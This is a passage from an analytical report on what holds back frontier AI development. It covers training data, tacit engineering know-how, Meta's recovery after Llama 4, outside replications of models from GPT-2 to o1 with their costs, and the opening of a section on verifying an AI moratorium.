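| 4 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

The argument works if the delay factor is constant. If it grows quickly enough, progress slows instead of speeding up. It could grow because AI systems would create their training examples on the same limited supply of chips that runs experiments, and because each generation might need more thought to improve on the last. It could also shrink as AI becomes cheaper to run. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

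Forethought treats a similar problem with algorithms as more serious. It says that if algorithms improved half as fast without growth in training compute, the measure that determines whether progress accelerates would also halve, and progress might never accelerate. The same could be true of data if much of past progress came from human expertise and AI could not replace that expertise at a steady cost. Forethought's best evidence against this is that data in many areas is already close to the best that humans can produce, yet overall progress has not obviously slowed. Its conclusion is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, and less convincing for research judgement.

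### Whether private data holds anyone back

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so few companies have more private data. Yet its Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, was "widely panned as a dud" (Fortune, 2026). Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, hired the company's chief executive and rebuilt its AI team. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta had also moved engineers into data collection, which some of them found mind-numbing.

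Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and made the company competitive again. *Life After Llama* reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at interpreting charts, by 86.4% to 82.8%, but lost by 47 to 57 on an index of coding tests. Owning a great deal of private data was not enough to keep Meta at the frontier, but it is unclear whether the data was useless or Meta made little use of it. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because Meta changed its staff, management and data supply at about the same time.

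The Scale AI deal also affected Meta's competitors, which did not want a supplier that Meta partly owned. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Fortune (2025) reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that Microsoft and xAI were looking to reduce their business with it. OpenAI and Google both released stronger models later that year. This is only modest evidence that suppliers are replaceable, because OpenAI said that Scale provided a small fraction of its data and that it had already begun to move to other suppliers, including Mercor.

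Meta lost a supplier, Mercor, less than a year later. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through a piece of open-source software and took about four terabytes of data. Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and had not resumed it by late July. Meta still released a new version of Muse Spark that month. The loss did not stop Meta's development, though a few months may be too short for its effects to show.

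The breach may have revealed how several laboratories choose and label their data. The Next Web argues that such methods are harder to replicate than a dataset. A shared supplier can therefore leak information more valuable than the examples it sells. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the breach but kept working with Mercor, which later bought Deeptune, a maker of RL environments.

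These cases suggest that access to private data collections does not limit leaders or followers, at least for general capability. Specialised industrial or medical skills could be different, because the only good examples may belong to companies that refuse to share them. Forethought notes that business customers commonly want AI companies to promise never to train on their data.

Companies behind the frontier may soon find expert work easier to buy as well. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Chinese companies could then hire some of the same experts as OpenAI and Anthropic, if they could afford them and governments allowed the sales.

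## Skilled people and unwritten know-how

Besides experts to write training examples, developers need people who know how to train the model. This takes both talent, meaning the number of able people a developer has, and tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that a team builds up by working together. If a laboratory replaced its whole staff overnight with equally clever people from other fields, it would keep its talent but lose most of its tacit knowledge. Meta's recovery in 2026 suggests that a company with enough money can buy both within about a year, although Meta was also buying chips and data. A group that can't hire experienced people may need longer, but there is little direct evidence about that.

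### Lasers, sapphires and bombs

Early in his career, the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He told Physics Today that he had planned to study how information travels. He found that no laboratory got the laser to work from published papers alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built one.

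In a later case, physicists achieved a difficult measurement only after weeks of such contact. The quality factor of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 4 × 10^8 for sapphire, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10^7. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows a group in Glasgow that was trying to match the Russians. Its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit brought success. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the group measured a value above 10^8. One of the Glasgow physicists soon repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

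The group said it had mostly learned patience. It used to accept a reading that came up several times in one morning, whereas the Russian went on changing the settings by tiny amounts for days. He also saved time by using a rougher vacuum for trial runs, and he hung the crystal from a very short thread. A published diagram showed the short thread, but readers could easily take the diagram for a schematic. The thread also needed grease, and according to Nature, Western researchers struggled with lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

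Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people pass on through personal contact. The table adds a possible example of each from AI.

| Kind | Why papers do not convey it | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it secret or has no space for it | The mix of data in a pretraining run |
| Mismatched salience | The newcomer does not know what to ask, and the expert does not know what needs saying | Whether a rare crash is worth investigating |
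| Ostensive | Words and pictures are no substitute for showing it | What a healthy training run looks like |
| Unrecognised | The expert does not know that it matters | A default setting in old code |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Fluency in the field's way of talking |

He classes the vacuum and the length of the thread as concealed knowledge or mismatched salience. An author who knew what readers were missing could have written both down. Much of what people call tacit knowledge is like this and can become public quickly once somebody decides to explain it.

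In 1995, Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* argued that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told Mackenzie and Spinardi that even their largest simulation programs still required human judgement. The US had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. If they died without training successors, others could reinvent the bomb, but they would have to repeat much of the learning.

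The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war. There is also a well-known counterexample from the 1960s, when an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information. They produced a credible design, as Nautilus recounts. But they never had to build it, and Mackenzie and Spinardi's argument is largely about the engineering skills needed to build a bomb. The two also concede that people who took short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

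The analogy with AI has an important limit. If AI engineers' know-how disappeared, new models would be harder to make, but anyone with an existing model's weights could still run it.

### What AI engineers know

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, along with the log its engineers kept during training. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. At times the model's error also rose sharply when it should have been falling. The engineers then went back to a saved copy of the model, reduced the size of each update and resumed. They had to judge how far back to go and how much to change.

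OpenAI staff described similar work in a 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, which Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises and Lockwood quotes at length. After the training run began, they spent much of their time watching graphs of the model's error, which one speaker compared to "reading tea leaves". The graphs often looked very bad, but about half the time nothing was wrong.

One fault caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it would have been easy to ignore. The team also had several other problems that seemed unrelated. When its members voted on the likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a programming library that much of the field uses. Most users never run the code that contained the bug. Fixing it solved all the problems.

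Engineers also have to know which small experiments predict the results of large ones. OpenAI's team started work about a year before the training run and did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk, but they were still surprised by how different parts of the method scaled.

Running the cluster takes another set of skills. No single cluster was big enough for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the training run over several and change how its software tracked the model's state. Failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new, and became rarer as the team understood it better. Training was also far too slow at first. At one point the team's status tracker showed an estimate of two years for the run, which fell as engineers fixed problems during training.

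Finally, engineers have to judge data, including test data. OpenAI measures progress partly by how well a model predicts text it has never seen. If that text is too similar to the training data, a method that only helps the model memorise will seem to make it more intelligent. The team's best test material was OpenAI's internal code, because the company had never published it. This technique is valuable, but any company with private code can use it after hearing about it once.

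Much of this know-how consists of secrets, hard work and experience with particular machines, and less of it is impossible to write down. It also doesn't produce consistent results. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from a single developer. They suggest that part of the spread may come from experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning. Errors in the compute estimates may also account for part of it. Still, the spread would probably be smaller if a team's know-how reliably made its models efficient.

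### Meta's failure and recovery

Meta had plenty of compute when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model was weak. Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two versions, scored 18 on the index of general capability run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. A year later, Meta's next major model scored 52, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Fortune reported that Meta had spent billions of dollars in between to staff and equip its rebuilt AI team.

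Meta caught up more slowly in practical work than on the overall index. On a test of real-world work tasks, its Muse Spark model scored 1,427, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. In July, an updated version still trailed the leaders on a coding benchmark. By August, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, another update had significantly improved Meta's results on office work. That version scored 54 on the overall index, seven points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.

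In October Meta released Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the company's "ground-up overhaul" to 14 months earlier. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that the model scored 56 on an AI index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores from different months are not always comparable. Muse Spark scored 52 in April but 43 on the version of the index in use by August.

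The failure of Llama 4 is good evidence that compute and money are not enough without people who can use them well. It does not prove that Meta lacked tacit knowledge, because a capable team can also make a bad bet, and Meta had trained the Llama 3 models successfully only a year before.

The recovery is harder to interpret. The rise from 18 to 52 overstates it, because Muse Spark was a reasoning model and Llama 4 Maverick was not. According to Meta's figures, reported by VentureBeat, Muse Spark achieved its reasoning abilities with less than a tenth of Llama 4 Maverick's compute, which suggests better methods. But Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency across the field improves about tenfold a year, so Meta may have gained little more than a competent team would have by adopting others' discoveries.

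Meta also had more compute for the later models. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre, and it credits larger base models for the better results on unfamiliar tasks. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Fried (2026) called the release a test of Meta's investments in both researchers and computing. The release can't show how much each investment contributed, because it tests both at once.

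Meta spent heavily and recovered within a year, which suggests that a team doesn't need many years to develop the know-how for a frontier model. A company that can hire its rivals' staff seems able to rebuild a team in about the time it takes to build a data centre, or less. A newcomer could take much longer if experts refuse its offers or its government bars it from hiring them.

### A new company with chips, and one with experts

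xAI went from its founding in 2023 to a competitive model, Grok 3, in less than two years. By August 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, was level with Meta in third place among American developers on the Artificial Analysis index. It was a new company, but its founders included researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, so they brought tacit knowledge with them. They could also use methods and software that did not exist when OpenAI was learning to train large models.

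xAI appears to have made up for some of its disadvantages with chips. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and its estimates make Grok 4's training run the largest known. That fits the idea that compute can replace some know-how, if a company can afford enough of it. But inefficiency is not proof of inexperience. A company in a hurry might reasonably spend more on chips so as not to spend months looking for a better method. Few other newcomers could raise as much money as xAI did.

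Thinking Machines, a start-up founded in 2025, offers a partial contrast. Its founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer and recruited several experienced colleagues. The company raised about $2 billion that year, while OpenAI expected to spend $9 billion on research and training compute alone. In November 2026 it released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, far below the leading models, although few models with so few active parameters are as capable.

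This is weak evidence that experts can make efficient models but need many more chips to reach the frontier. A model called "Mini" is probably not the best its makers could produce, and the company may have chosen to compete on efficiency. Its compute is not public, and it lost some of its expertise when some of its founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot are stronger examples of able teams with too few chips. Their models are good but trail the best American ones by months.

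### What pay shows

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Offers at the top of the market are much larger. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

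High pay shows that skilled researchers are scarce relative to demand. Companies would not offer so much if they could easily find equally good people for less. Epoch AI suggests that higher pay helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

But the gap in pay is weak evidence that American researchers are better, because a researcher is worth more to a company that can give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, the benefit of one more researcher is proportional to (compute per researcher)^0.45, so ten times as much compute per researcher makes the same person about 2.8 times as valuable. That could explain the whole pay gap between the two countries even if DeepSeek's recruits were just as talented. However, the exponent is an assumption, and DeepSeek's disadvantage in compute per researcher may be smaller than tenfold.

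Junior salaries are also a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because new graduates have not had time to acquire much of it. Offers to senior staff reflect it better, but a company may also make them to learn about a competitor's plans or to weaken the competitor. When Meta hires someone from OpenAI, the number of people who can train a frontier model stays the same. Such bidding can raise pay enormously, but an outsider cannot tell from the pay how long it would take to train more people with these skills.

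### How know-how spreads

Collins describes several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, all of which have happened in AI. People explain what they had not thought to mention, scientists make sense of habits that nobody understood, staff carry skills from one group to another, and eventually somebody packages the procedure so that users no longer need the skill.

Staff move in both directions between rich and poor developers. Epoch AI cites researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral and academics who joined companies with far more compute. As a rough guide to how much a company gains from its competitors' knowledge, it points to a study of other industries. In that study, a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. The study measured market value, not technical progress, so it can't settle the question.

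Knowing that something is possible also saves effort. A physicist who built helium-neon lasers told Collins, "Once you know it will go you can do it." Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. If the rumour is true, an experienced team may have needed only the announcement to know which of its own ideas to pursue, though Anthropic might also have been working on the method already. Anthropic has one of the world's best-equipped teams, so a newcomer would need longer in either case.

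Published reports have made large training runs less dependent on unwritten know-how. Meta published a detailed log of what went wrong while it trained OPT-175B, and Cursor warned in a 2026 report about training failures with 4-bit numbers. In 2025 Moonshot reported that it had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error, and it published the technique it credited. Companies have more reason to publicise smooth runs than bad ones, but anyone can now read how Moonshot's method works.

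According to OpenAI's staff, retraining GPT-4 would now be much easier than the original training. In the conversation about GPT-4.5, Altman asked how small a team at OpenAI could do it from scratch, using everything the company now knew and all its existing systems. Alex Paino answered that it would probably take five to ten people. He added that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a model of similar ability, with far fewer people than GPT-4.5 required.

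Business Insider contrasted those five to ten people with the hundreds who had supposedly made the original GPT-4. But in Deciphr AI's notes, the remark about "hundreds of people" refers to GPT-4.5, so the two numbers are not a before-and-after comparison for the same model.

The question also assumed that the team would come from OpenAI and have its code, data, chips and experience, all of which ten good engineers elsewhere would lack. Paino's answer is better evidence that a company can build its know-how into software and then need fewer people. A rival that obtained the software would still need people who understood it, but perhaps only a handful. If so, a small group leaving OpenAI could spread the ability to build older models much further than the size of the company's staff suggests.

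The frontier is different because its problems keep changing. OpenAI's chief system architect said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the system it had used for GPT-4, and he expected another tenfold increase to require much better ways of coping with failures. Know-how about one generation of models therefore stops being scarce within a few years, but the leaders have to develop more for each new generation.

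### Whether AI assistants can teach it

AI assistants could spread know-how faster, because a newcomer can now ask for help at every step. An assistant trained on the public logs, papers and bug reports could examine a failing run and suggest causes that a beginner would not think of. That would help most with mismatched salience, where the newcomer does not know what to ask.

AI assistants are less likely to be able to supply know-how that companies have kept secret or that their engineers have never noticed. They can still try to rediscover it by experiment, much as the Russian physicist kept adjusting his apparatus. They can keep trying without getting tired, but each attempt at training a large model uses chips. A newcomer with AI assistants could therefore need more compute to make up for missing know-how.

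You On AI Field Guide's *Harry Collins* says that in 2026 Collins compared a language model with the way gravitational-wave physicists talk among themselves, and concluded that the model lacked the knowledge such a community shares. This is a reason for caution about expert judgement in a small field. But talking fluently with physicists is a different skill from finding a bug in a training run, where an assistant can test its guess by seeing whether the crashes stop.

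METR's finding that AI at Anthropic speeds up research mainly by helping researchers is more relevant to frontier work. But those researchers already had the know-how, so the finding does not show how much the same assistant would help a beginner. To find out, somebody would have to give capable engineers with no experience of large training runs the same chips and budget, and let only half of them use an assistant. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Researchers could run a cheaper one by planting faults like OpenAI's summation bug in small training runs and measuring how long each group takes to find them.

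## What outsiders' attempts to reproduce leading models show

Outside groups have often tried to match a leading model without its developer's help. Several came close within months, so secrecy alone did not hold them back for long. But the groups that copied GPT-2 and GPT-3 still used about as much computing power as OpenAI had. Nobody has run a controlled trial of what newcomers to AI development lack, and the record of these attempts is one-sided because groups announce their successes and seldom mention their failures.

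### What makes a test fair

A claim to have reproduced a model can mean several things. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, counts a model as reproduced only if the copy has the same design, starts from random weights and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Most claims mean only that the copy has similar ability, whatever its design, and this looser standard is more useful for judging who can build what.

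The tests also have to be broad, because a copy that beats the original on one test can do worse on another. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, describes training his own versions of the smallest GPT-2 model. Some predicted unseen text better than OpenAI's original but did worse than it after he trained them to follow instructions. He suspects this is because OpenAI used much more training data.

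How long outsiders take to match a leading model depends on the starting date. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1 but about 14 months after OpenAI had an early form of the method behind o1.

The cost of developing a model should include experiments and failed runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip time used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Final training runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, so counting only those runs would understate the total more than fivefold. Many published figures leave out experiments and failed runs. For example, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 chip-hours and €500,000 for training a model, a total that covers only training phases.

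Finally, it matters what help the group had, which could be papers, code, open weights, a stronger model's answers, or only the knowledge that the task was possible. This help can be easy to miss in accounts of the work. *It's All Training* (2026), a recipe for small models, reports 16,044 chip-hours, an unusually thorough count that includes exploratory work. But the recipe also relied on training examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the count leaves out the compute behind those examples.

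### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version. It also withheld the training data and the code for assembling it, saying release was too risky, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Six months after the announcement, two master's students at Brown who had never worked on language models released a replica.

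*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2. They adapted another group's code for a similar model, kept nearly all its settings, and rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Although they never learned how OpenAI had filtered its pages, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets.

The training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google donated. OpenAI's own run had cost about $43,000, according to a calculation by Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). The students therefore saved nothing on the training run, though they avoided the expense of finding out that such a model was worth training. They still needed a sponsor to supply the computing power.

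### GPT-3

GPT-3 took longer to copy. OpenAI published it in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful copy by Rethink Priorities' count, 23 months later. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) tested Meta's model on 16 language tasks. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On one of those three, the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they tested GPT-3 itself, so some of the apparent gap may come from differences in how the two companies ran the test.

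Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, counts Meta's OPT as a failure because it fell short of GPT-3 on a wider range of tasks. Yang blames the many changes Meta's engineers made to the settings during training, as well as data work that OpenAI never disclosed, especially its filter for low-quality pages. Both models trained on about 300 billion tokens, but OPT's came from a collection of only 180 billion, so OPT trained on much of its text more than once.

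Yang's list is plausible, but nobody retrained OPT with just one of the items corrected, so we don't know which of them mattered. Some of the evidence also comes from later versions of GPT-3, which had extra training. Meta seems to have come close on standard tests but may have fallen short in general use.

Rethink Priorities estimates the costs as follows.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
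| All compute, with experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better hardware explains much of the saving. Both runs took about 3 × 10^23 operations, but Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

Rethink Priorities concludes that compute was the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise, and that each could partly substitute for the other. With about $2 million for compute, a group would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have made more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. These are one researcher's estimates, with wide margins of error.

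### AlphaFold 2

In late 2020 DeepMind won CASP14, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, with AlphaFold 2. DeepMind described the method at a conference but did not publish it until 15 July 2021. The same day, a group led from the University of Washington published its own system, RoseTTAFold.

*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five general ideas the team took from DeepMind's talk. The team tried many ways of combining these ideas and added one of their own. Their model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, according to numbers that Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10^21.

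Nobody knows why RoseTTAFold fell ten points short of DeepMind's model. Baek and colleagues suggest that their chips had too little memory for larger models, or even for training on large proteins whole. They also suggest that DeepMind may have had a better design, and note that it reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed minutes on one chip. Either a shortage of compute or a shortage of know-how could explain the gap.

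These academics were also unusual outsiders. The Washington laboratory had come second in the same contest, so it already had the expertise and lacked only DeepMind's newest ideas.

### Reasoning models after o1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best known of the reasoning models that followed o1, and it came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1.

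The tenfold difference is much less certain than it looks because the figure for o1 is a guess. Outsiders can calculate R1's compute fairly well because DeepSeek published the sizes of the model and its training data. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. If o1 started from a smaller model, the difference is smaller.

It is also unclear what help DeepSeek had. OpenAI described its method only in outline, but DeepSeek could have trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Some analysts look for signs of this by comparing the words that different models overuse. Their results could mean that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's output and later switched to Google's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence.

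### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model it built R1 on, in 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that cost $5.576 million. People soon repeated the figure as the whole cost of matching OpenAI.

The figure is believable for what it covers. If each chip achieved 30% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, that many hours would give 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches an estimate from V3's size and training data. The figure excludes staff, the later training that turned V3 into R1, and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. Pricing the chips at an hourly rent also leaves out the difficulty of getting a large cluster.

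No public accounts show DeepSeek's total spending on research compute. If its final run took a similar share of that spending as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the total would have been between $24 million and $56 million. This is a rough estimate, because the three companies' experiments served several models and DeepSeek may have been more frugal.

The dispute is mostly about which costs to compare. It is a mistake to compare the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's final run with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024. The fairer comparison is with OpenAI's final runs that year, which cost roughly $480 million by Denain and Wu's figures, though that money paid for several models. DeepSeek still looks cheaper, but by a much smaller margin. Epoch AI likewise considers many claims about R1's cheapness overstated.

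A competent group that follows DeepSeek's published method might need a budget closer to the cost of the final training run, while a company that wants to develop such a method needs the larger sum, as well as the staff.

### Two fully open models

Olmo 3 can be examined in more detail, because the Allen Institute released the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. Its target was also a model from a company behind the frontier, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which came out about seven months earlier. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the largest reasoning version narrowed the gap to Qwen 3 with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI made a stronger claim in its summary, that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size.

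At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour, Olmo 3's final runs would have cost about $3 million and the whole project about $17 million. The total excludes 4.9 million hours used to generate training data on a supercomputer with different chips. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip-hours, which is within the range for the companies Denain and Wu studied. The share was 68.5% for pretraining and over 91% for every stage of post-training. Access to other groups' papers and models had not removed the need to experiment, though a research institute may run more experiments than a group that only wants to copy a model.

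*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) documents the Allen Institute's next model, which was built to test a new design, not to copy another developer's model. The model can still be compared with Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, which is about the same size and a year older.

| | Olmo Hybrid | Qwen 3 8B | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10^23 FLOP) | 2.6 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | 55.1 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
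| Coding | 32.4 | 46.2 | 30.3 |

Alibaba used nearly seven times as much compute for Qwen 3 as was used for Olmo Hybrid, but that may not fully explain Qwen 3's lead. Moonshot's Kimi Linear did slightly better than Qwen 3 in mathematics with less than half of Olmo Hybrid's compute, though it was no better than Olmo Hybrid in coding. Kimi Linear's mixture-of-experts design saves compute, and its training data may also have been better suited to mathematics.

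### The cases side by side

| Model and target | Result | Delay | Final training | With experiments | Main help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2, GPT-2 | Similar at predicting text | 6 months | $50,000 | – | Paper, another group's code |
| OPT-175B, GPT-3 | Similar on 10 of 16 tasks, worse on 3 | 23 months | $1.7 million | $6 million | Paper, public code and data |
| RoseTTAFold, AlphaFold 2 | 80.3% against 90.2% on one measure | 7 months | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | – | A conference talk |
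| DeepSeek-R1, o1 | Close on some benchmarks | 4 months | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | – | An announcement, perhaps answers |
| Olmo 3, Qwen 3 32B | Somewhat behind on reasoning tests | 7 months | 1.5 million chip-hours | 8.3 million chip-hours | Papers, other models' answers |
| Olmo Hybrid, Qwen 3 8B | Behind in mathematics and coding | 12 months | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | – | Papers, earlier Olmo work |

A fast copy is good evidence that secrecy was not what limited the group that made it. The Brown students lacked OpenAI's data and the Washington group lacked DeepMind's paper, yet both came close within seven months. But none of the copies was clearly better than its target, so they are evidence about catching up, not about taking the lead.

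These attempts are poor evidence that compute was unimportant. The copies of GPT-2 and GPT-3 took about as much compute as the originals, and RoseTTAFold took about half as much. R1's apparent tenfold saving depends on the guess about o1. By the time a group makes a copy, chips are often cheaper and methods better, and the original developers have moved on to newer models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a broad knowledge test. So a group that matches an old model with modest resources has benefited from several years of other people's progress.

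### What it is worth to know that something works

Epoch AI calls one source of that benefit the "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that other runners broke soon after Roger Bannister did. Once one laboratory succeeds, others know that success is possible and put more people and chips into the effort.

Suppose testing a new method at a useful scale costs $20 million, and a company gives each candidate a one in ten chance of working. It should expect to spend $200 million per success. If a competitor's announcement raises that chance to one in two, the expected cost falls to $40 million. The announcement saves most of the research compute, but the company must still pay for the final run.

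Rethink Priorities found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the development of similar models more than anything else did. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not fully grasped how useful such a model would be. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Rethink Priorities estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months (90% range 1 to 18 months) to discover GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it.

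Smaller groups heard the same news on the same day, but Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group publicly built such a model on its own in the following two years. Knowing that something works seems to save a developer several months if it already has chips and engineers, and much less time if it doesn't.

### Failed, hidden and missing copies

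A group that fails to reproduce a model, or never tries, may have lacked compute, know-how or interest. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried to reproduce GPT-3 and had not succeeded by late 2022. The only other explicit attempt Rethink Priorities knew of was Meta's. Two attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the count would miss groups that gave up quietly.

Selection bias also makes copying look faster than it usually is. Suppose ten groups start copying a model on the day it is announced. Three succeed, after 6, 12 and 24 months, and seven give up. People will remember that copying took six months, although the successful groups took 14 months on average and most groups failed.

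Early claims to have reproduced a model can also be overstated. Another person who trained a model of GPT-2's size in 2019 conceded in *Addendum* that releasing it would not have had the same impact as releasing the original.

Some fast successes are published late or never, which biases the record the other way. DeepMind delayed publishing Gopher by an estimated nine months, and a company that copies a competitor's method for internal use may never mention it. Because the public record is biased in both directions, it can't provide a reliable average delay.

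### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would give an outside team as much compute as a frontier developer has, but no access to frontier models. The team would need able engineers who had never worked at a leading laboratory. They could read published papers, but could not use other developers' model weights or train on those models' answers. They also could not use AI coding assistants and would have to filter chatbot output from their web text, because either could bring in help from stronger models.

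A second set of teams would get a tenth of the compute but every kind of help, including former staff of leading laboratories. The organisers would fix the tests in advance, keep the questions private, count every chip-hour and publish the results even if all the teams failed. They would need several teams of each kind, because a single team might just be unlucky.

If the teams with chips alone matched the frontier and the teams with help alone did not, compute would be the main limit on catching up. The reverse result would point to know-how and access to stronger models. If both groups fell short, a newcomer probably needs both compute and help. xAI's case can't separate the two effects, because the company had both chips and experienced founders.

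The cost explains why nobody has done this. At DeepSeek-V3's training speed and the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed, one run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $930 million. Adding experiments in the same proportion as Olmo 3's would bring the total to around $5 billion per team. A test at the scale of the original GPT-4 would cost about $220 million per team, which a government could afford. But the engineers could draw on everything published since 2023, so success would show only that GPT-4's methods are no longer scarce.

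## How a moratorium could be checked, input by input

A moratorium needs rules that governments can check, and the input that limits developers most may not be the easiest to observe. Compute is the easiest because it requires factories, buildings and power, but photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing. Weights, data and algorithms are files or ideas, so inspectors would depend mostly on people and records. As methods improve, developers could train a dangerous model at sites too small for inspectors to find.

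### What verification means

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Anyone designing such a mechanism has to decide who will inspect, what they will observe, and how many missed violations and false alarms are acceptable.

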